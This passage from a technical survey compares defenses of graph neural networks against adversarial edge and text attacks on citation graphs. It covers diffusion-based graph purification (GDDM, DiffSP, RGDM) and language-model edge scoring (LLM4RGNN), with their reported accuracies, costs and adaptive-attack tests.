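To save time, GDDM first picks the nodes that should gain an edge at each step, then considers only pairs of those nodes. If a node still lacks $n$ of its edges and each has a probability $q$ of returning at this step, GDDM picks the node with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For three missing edges and $q = 0.2$, that is 49%. GDDM takes each node's target number of edges from the attacked graph, so if an attacker adds five edges to a node, its target is five too high.

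Two filters correct the result:

- After each step, GDDM deletes every generated edge that is not in the attacked graph. The final graph therefore contains no new edges, but GDDM also can't restore edges that the attacker deleted.
- Near the end, it removes the edges whose ends have the most different features, provided that at least one end has few neighbors.

The first filter is essential. Without it, accuracy on Cora was 32.5% at every attack rate, while the full method reached 78.7% at a 5% rate. The generator alone evidently doesn't recreate a useful citation network, which is unsurprising because it is given the papers' degrees but not their words. Replacing the generator with a random selection of the same number of edges from the attacked graph would show how much it contributes.

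The feature filter has a smaller effect. At a 25% attack rate on Cora, removing it lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 66.9%. The filter uses the squared distance between feature lists, which for binary features is the number of words found in only one of the two papers. This measure tends to give short papers smaller distances. Two papers with five words each and none in common differ in 10 words, while two papers with 30 words each that share half of them differ in 30. The filter would remove the edge between the longer papers first, while a Jaccard filter would first remove the edge between the shorter ones.

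#### Different strategies for different attacks

For an attack on the whole graph, GDDM starts from an empty graph and rebuilds everything. For a targeted attack, it removes all the edges that touch the target nodes and rebuilds only those. To use the targeted strategy, a defender has to know that the attack is targeted and which nodes the attacker chose. EDoG was designed to work without this kind of information.

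He and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. The table gives accuracy on the targets after Nettack made five changes to each and the defender trained on the attacked graph. All the targets had more than ten neighbors.

| Graph | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | DiffSP | GDDM, whole-graph strategy | GDDM, targeted strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.6% | 63.2% | 74.5% | 62.1% | 78.7% |
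| Citeseer | 43.3% | 52.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| Pubmed | 65.8% | 83.5% | Out of memory | 77.4% | 86.9% |

With the targeted strategy, GDDM has the highest accuracy on all three graphs. Without it, GDDM is less accurate than Jaccard-GCN on Cora and Pubmed, so most of its advantage on those two graphs comes from being given the targets. It does nearly as well without them only on Citeseer. A defender could use a node detector such as DETECTA to find likely targets, but GDDM would then also rebuild the edges of every node flagged by mistake.

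#### Transfer to another graph

For Pubmed, He and colleagues used a model trained only on Cora. This works because the generator takes degrees as input, which any graph has, rather than a particular list of words. Citation networks also tend to have similar degree distributions. When they instead trained the model on QM9, a collection of small molecules, accuracy on Pubmed fell from 86.9% to 69.7%.

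Transfer makes GDDM more practical because the defender needs only a similar clean graph, rather than a clean copy of the attacked graph. However, the 86.9% result still depends on knowing the targets.

### RGDM

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no clean graph. It leaves the attacked graph as it is and adds synthetic nodes with features, edges and class labels. A classifier then trains on the enlarged graph, where the extra examples can outweigh some of the misleading evidence.

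The main risk is that a generator trained on an attacked graph will reproduce the attack. RGDM tries to prevent this in the autoencoder, a network that compresses each node and its neighborhood into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct them:

- Edge selection gives each edge a score between 0 and 1 and ignores edges that score 0.5 or less when compressing a node's neighborhood. The training loss also discourages the autoencoder from reconstructing them.
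- Low-rank regularization acts on the matrix $Z$ of compressed nodes. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$, the penalty is the sum of all those after the first $r_0$. With eigenvalues of 10, 5, 1 and 0.5 and $r_0 = 2$, it is 1.5.

The penalty is useful if the strongest patterns contain most of the class information and the weaker ones contain more of the attack, as Wang and colleagues found on three citation graphs. On Pubmed, the strongest 20% of the patterns accounted for 78% of the class information. Unlike SVD-GCN, RGDM doesn't apply the low-rank approximation to the graph itself.

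A diffusion model then learns to generate new compressed nodes of a chosen class, each of which is a list of numbers. It adds noise to these numbers rather than to edges, so it can make small changes, as an image model does. A decoder turns each generated list into a node with features and edges to existing nodes.

All the adversarial edges remain. On Citeseer, adding 785 synthetic edges lowers the ratio of the attacker's changes to total edges from 25% to about 20.6%. Wang and colleagues point out that the ratio falls only because the total is larger, and that this doesn't prove the classifier is more robust.

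#### What the added nodes contribute

After Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, RGDM raised a GCN's accuracy from 47.5% to 61.4%. SG-GSR, the filtering method of In and colleagues, was already more robust and gained much less from RGDM. Its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.1% on Cora and by 1.0 to 2.6 points on three other graphs. RGDM also improved both classifiers on clean graphs, so part of its benefit comes from having more labeled examples.

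Wang and colleagues then added the parts of RGDM one at a time to DoG, an earlier node generator. With SG-GSR on the attacked Cora graph, DoG's synthetic nodes lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 75.6%. Adding edge selection raised it to 76.6%, and adding low-rank regularization raised it to 77.4%. Accuracy exceeded that of SG-GSR alone only after they also replaced the decoder with a sparser one, which raised it to 79.1%.

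They also used DiffSP and GDDM to purify the attacked graphs before training SG-GSR. Both lowered its accuracy on all four graphs. On Polblogs, for example, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.6% with DiffSP and 84.8% with GDDM. DiffSP's designers had tested it only against evasion attacks, and this comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Still, it suggests that rebuilding a graph can hurt a strong classifier more by removing useful edges than it helps by removing false ones.

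#### The adaptive test

Wang and colleagues tested RGDM against an attacker who knows the generator, the edge selection, the low-rank penalty and the classifier. This attacker runs Metattack on the final graph, including the synthetic nodes, and may make as many changes as the ordinary attack makes at a 25% rate. In a stronger version, the attacker also follows gradients through a smooth approximation of the edge selection. The table shows percentage accuracy, first for SG-GSR alone and then for SG-GSR with RGDM.

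| Graph | Ordinary Metattack | Attack on the final graph | Attack through edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 → 79.1 | 74.8 → 77.8 | 74.5 → 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 → 75.3 | 69.5 → 73.4 | 69.2 → 72.4 |
| Polblogs | 87.8 → 88.8 | 84.7 → 87.6 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
| Pubmed | 87.2 → 88.6 | 84.9 → 87.2 | 84.6 → 86.3 |

RGDM still helps in every case, although its accuracy is 2.2 to 2.9 points lower under the stronger version of the attack than under the ordinary one. Neither of the other two diffusion papers tests an attack designed against its own method.

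Wang and colleagues conclude that RGDM withstood these particular attacks, not that it is immune to adaptive attacks in general. They tested a single budget, and the gradient through edge selection is an approximation, so the attacker may have missed more harmful changes. The attack also doesn't follow gradients through the whole random process that generates the nodes.

Another limitation is that the attacker changes the graph after RGDM has generated the synthetic nodes, whereas a real attacker would more likely change the original graph first. The generator would then learn from those changes, and the attacker could choose edges that make it produce misleading nodes. Following gradients through edge selection covers part of this possibility. A fuller test would change the original graph, retrain RGDM from scratch, and optimize the attack over the whole sequence.

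### Computing costs

DiffSP takes a lot of compute and memory because it considers every pair of nodes at every step. Pubmed has about 194 million pairs, so DiffSP ran out of memory on it in experiments by He and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues report a result for DiffSP on Pubmed, so the limit may depend on hardware or implementation.

He and colleagues measured the training time per epoch on Cora. DiffSP took 23.6 seconds, ProGNN 3.6, GDDM 2.5 and Jaccard-GCN 0.009. These figures don't give the total training time, because the methods may need different numbers of epochs, and GDDM can reuse a model from another graph.

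Wang and colleagues report that training RGDM's autoencoder and diffusion model on one NVIDIA A100, a data-center processor, took about an hour in total on Cora and five hours on Pubmed. The sparse decoder cut the autoencoder's training time on Pubmed from 480 minutes to 153. It divides Pubmed's nodes into 100 clusters, predicts which clusters a new node connects to, and looks for neighbors only in those clusters. In a separate experiment, KCES needed only seconds on the same graph.

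### Getting suspicion scores from a diffusion model

None of the three papers reports how well its method identifies adversarial edges, whether by AUC or by the share of removed edges that were adversarial. Their evidence is almost entirely about classification accuracy, which RGDM raises even though it leaves every adversarial edge in place.

All three methods could produce such scores with little extra work. RGDM's edge selection already gives each edge a number. GDDM's output is a subset of the attacked graph, so the missing edges are the suspected adversarial edges. With DiffSP, a defender could rebuild the graph 100 times and count how often each edge is absent. An edge missing from 80 of the rebuilt graphs would get a suspicion score of 0.8. EDoG's generator also averages over a random process. The researchers could calculate the AUC of any of these scores using the attacks they have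 already simulated.

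## Language models that judge edges from the nodes' text

An attacker who adds a false citation between two papers leaves their abstracts unchanged. For every edge in a graph, a language model can compare the two abstracts and judge whether one paper has any reason to cite the other. Feature-similarity filters such as Jaccard-GCN also compare the papers' text, but they only count shared words. A language model can also detect that two papers with different vocabularies deal with related problems.

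Text also stays reliable however many edges the attacker adds. In a citation graph, for example, a paper's abstract does not depend on its citations. EDoG and LEO, by contrast, have to learn from a graph that contains the false edges.

### Scoring a pair of abstracts

Suppose a citation graph has an edge between these two invented papers:

- *Estimating a Mean from Corrupted Samples*. We propose an estimator for data in which up to a tenth of the observations are wrong, and derive a bound on its error.
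- *Nest Sites of Three Seabirds*. We recorded where three species nested on one island over five summers, and describe how they divided the cliffs between them.

The language model reads both texts and gives a relevance score from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 6 (directly relevant). These papers have no problem or method in common, so the score might be 1. A defender who removes every edge with a score of 4 or less would remove this one.

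Suppose the second abstract instead estimates the average weight of seabird eggs from old records full of copying errors. The papers still belong to different fields and share few words, but the first is clearly useful for the second. The score might rise to 5, and the edge would stay. A detector that relies on shared neighbors or classes could easily flag this genuine citation.

The score measures how plausible a citation is, not whether it is real. A forged citation between two papers on robust estimation would probably score 5 or 6, while a genuine citation that only credits a piece of software might score 2.

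### LLM4RGNN

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, first tested whether better text features would protect a classifier without removing the false edges. They ran Metattack at a rate of 20% against six graph neural networks that use language models to represent the text. On Cora and Pubmed, these networks lost an average of 23.1% of their accuracy, compared with 35.5% for an ordinary GCN.

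Their method, LLM4RGNN, uses a language model to find those edges. Asking GPT-4 about every pair of papers in Pubmed would have cost about $9.72 million, so they used it to train a smaller model:

1. They attacked a clean graph of 46,198 computer science papers with Metattack, Nettack and MinMax.
2. They gave GPT-4 the titles and abstracts at the two ends of an edge and asked for a short analysis and a score from 1 to 6. Some of the edges were adversarial and the others genuine.
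3. They kept an answer only if it was right, meaning a score of 1 to 3 for an adversarial edge or 4 to 6 for a genuine one.
4. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model small enough to run on one processor, on 26,518 of these examples.

The GPT-4 queries cost $247. The smaller model learned the task well. It missed 102 of the 1,053 adversarial edges on Cora, while GPT-4 missed 90 and GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning missed 186. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

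The third step gives cleaner examples but also removes the difficult ones. If GPT-4 gives a genuine citation a score of 2, that citation never reaches the smaller model, so the smaller model gets no examples of genuine citations between papers that look unrelated.

#### Removing and adding edges

LLM4RGNN removes every edge that scores at or below a threshold. In a test on graphs attacked by Metattack, a threshold of 4 worked best. Zhang and colleagues chose between 2, 3 and 4 for attacked graphs, but apparently used 1 or 2 for clean ones to avoid deleting too many edges. A defender who doesn't know whether an attack has taken place can't choose the threshold this way.

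A second, much lighter model looks for missing edges. It takes numerical representations of two papers' texts and predicts whether Mistral-7B would score the pair above 4. LLM4RGNN gives each node up to nine new edges, all with a predicted probability above a cutoff of at least 0.91. These edges can make up for those an attacker deleted.

#### Results

The table gives the accuracy of a GCN without and with LLM4RGNN, and the share of adversarial edges that the method removed. The attacker changed the graph before training. Ogbn-Arxiv and Ogbn-Products (a network of products) are samples of 12,000 to 14,000 nodes from larger graphs.

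| Graph | Metattack, 20%: accuracy | Metattack, 20%: edges removed | DICE, 40%: accuracy | DICE, 40%: edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.4% → 81.4% | 90.3% | 71.6% → 79.5% | 88.9% |
| Citeseer | 58.7% → 74.1% | 89.1% | 64.0% → 73.4% | 91.7% |
| Pubmed | 52.1% → 85.0% | 56.9% | 74.5% → 84.9% | 53.6% |
| Ogbn-Arxiv | 34.0% → 69.2% | 96.3% | 57.6% → 68.7% | 95.9% |
| Ogbn-Products | 57.6% → 76.6% | 69.5% | 66.3% → 77.0% | 94.4% |

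LLM4RGNN removed an average of 82.4% of the adversarial edges across all five graphs and three attack rates for each attack. When Nettack made five changes per target, LLM4RGNN raised accuracy on the targets from 55.1% to 84.1% on Cora and from 74.3% to 86.0% on Citeseer.

Like other detectors trained on simulated attacks, LLM4RGNN can detect edges from an attack that was not used to train it. It removed an average of 84.7% of the edges added by DICE, which was not used in training, compared with 80.1% for Metattack. But DICE is an easy test because it links random nodes of different classes, and papers in different classes usually have little in common.

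The model's performance depended more on the graph's subject than on the attack. It did best on Ogbn-Arxiv, whose papers resemble its training examples, and worst on Pubmed. All the papers in Pubmed are about diabetes, so even a random pair has something in common. This may be why the model missed so many false links there.

Accuracy on Pubmed recovered anyway, largely because of the added edges. Metattack had added about 8,700 edges, and LLM4RGNN left about 3,800 of them in place. It then added 97,057 edges to a graph that originally had 44,338. If it removed no clean edges, adversarial edges made up 2.6% of the final graph, compared with 7.8% without the additions. HANG-quad, a defense that changes the classifier instead of the graph, was almost as accurate on Pubmed (84.9%). On Cora, removing edges accounted for most of the gain. Accuracy was 78.7% after removal alone and 81.4% after the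 additions.

#### Clean edges and ranking

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many clean edges the method removes, so a defender cannot judge it from the 82.4% alone. As with LEO's filter, the method could remove many genuine citations for each false one if the attack is small.

They do not report an AUC either. With only six possible scores, many edges tie. An inspector with time to check 50 citations might find several hundred with a score of 1. A defender could get a finer ranking from the probabilities the model assigns to the six scores.

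#### Cost and the need for text

LLM4RGNN is slow compared with most edge detectors. Inference on the full Ogbn-Arxiv graph, which has 169,343 nodes and 1,166,243 edges, took about 7 hours, even with many queries running in parallel and only the 2,000 most similar papers considered as new neighbors for each node. Scoring the edges one at a time would have taken 15 days at 1.12 seconds per edge, the average on the smaller sample.

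The method also needs nodes with readable text. Papers, products and web pages have such text, but a host in a company network may have only an address and a record of its traffic. Zhang and colleagues leave graphs without text to future work.

### An attacker who has the language model

LLM4RGNN has been tested against one adaptive attack. The attacker has a copy of the fine-tuned model and adds only edges that the model scores 4 or higher, which pass a threshold of 3. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on Pubmed. At an attack rate of 10%, a GCN was 81.5% accurate without the defense and 84.8% with it.

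The model cannot detect the adversarial edges here because the attacker uses only edges that it accepts. The defended GCN stays accurate because those edges do less harm and the edges added by the defense dilute them. Ordinary Metattack lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy to 67.5% at the same rate.

The restriction weakened the attack a surprising amount. On Pubmed, 39% of the edges from ordinary Metattack got past the filter, so the attacker should have had many harmful edges to choose from. The paper doesn't name the algorithm that chose the adaptive edges, and a poor search could explain the result. A stronger test would run Metattack on the permitted edges alone and account for the edges that LLM4RGNN adds afterwards.

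### When the attacker also changes the text

The adaptive attacker in that test still does not change any of the abstracts. Zhang and colleagues replaced parts of the text at random on Cora and Citeseer, and accuracy changed by less than two points, but random replacements are not designed to make a false edge look plausible.

Whether a defender can trust the text depends on who writes it. Someone who forges a citation between two published papers usually can't rewrite either abstract. But on a social network, an attacker who creates a false friendship often controls one of the accounts and can edit its profile to match the new friend's. A match between the two profiles is then not independent evidence that the edge is genuine, because the attacker created both the match and the edge.

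Changing the text alone tends to do less damage than changing edges. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, a baseline with simple word features lost at most 7.9% of its accuracy under text attacks and 15.5% under Metattack. Combining the two usually did more damage. On Pubmed, one classifier with language-model features was 84.7% accurate under Metattack and 77.1% accurate when the attacker also rewrote sentences in the training texts. The paper tests its similarity filter only against attacks on edges, so it is unclear how well the filter would handle combined attacks.

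That combination adds a text attack to an edge attack without coordinating them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) coordinate the two in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*. Their attack uses a language model to connect a target node to an unrelated one and then edit the target's text to fit its new neighbor. It needs no access to the classifier, and it lowered performance by up to 76.3%. The edit removes some of the mismatch that would have revealed the false edge to a detector that compares the two texts. Chen and colleagues measured the damage to classifiers but did not test whether a model like LLM4RGNN would still flag the edge.

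In other attacks, the attacker adds new nodes and writes their text. *Intruding with Words* found that the need for readable text affects how strong the attack can be, and that defenders could easily improve their protection by representing the text differently or using a language model as the classifier. In *GraphTextack*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra later developed an attack of this kind against classifiers that use language-model features.

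#### Robustness to edges or to text

A defense that relies more on text to resist false edges may become easier to mislead through the text. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) found this trade-off on ten graphs in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*. With features from a modern text encoder, GNNGuard was among the best defenses against edges changed after training. When they changed the text instead, an ordinary GCN often did better than GNNGuard. In one test on Cora, they replaced individual words in 40% of the test papers. When the attacker and the defender used the same text encoder, GNNGuard was 49.6% accurate and the GCN 57.3%. When the defender used a different encoder, GNNGuard was 71.4% accurate and the GCN 87.4%, so keeping the encoder secret may help.

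Language models that classify nodes directly had a similar problem. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned one on the text of nodes and their neighbors, and it resisted false edges better than most specialized defenses. But when they rewrote the text of 80% of the training nodes in Citeseer, the language model's accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 5 to 10% for most graph neural networks.

One defense is to check the nodes' text before using it to judge edges. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) proposes GALGuard, which uses a language model to correct altered text and then applies defenses against false edges.

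Lei and colleagues' method, SFT-auto, trains a language model to recognize nodes whose text doesn't belong. The training examples include papers with text taken from another class and papers with no text, which the model must classify from their neighbors. If the model flags a paper's text, it ignores that text and relies on the neighbors. In their tests, SFT-auto was more consistent across edge and text attacks than the other methods.

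SFT-auto looks for false edges with a simpler rule. It flags a node if more than half of its neighbors have text representations whose cosine similarity to the node's own is below 0.5, and it removes dissimilar neighbors only from flagged nodes. A paper with four genuine neighbors and three false ones could therefore keep all seven. An attacker could also keep the similarity above the limit by choosing similar papers or editing the text. Lei and colleagues include a version of PGD, aimed at GNNGuard, that adds edges only between nodes with similar text representations. The same restriction would get edges past SFT-auto's rule.
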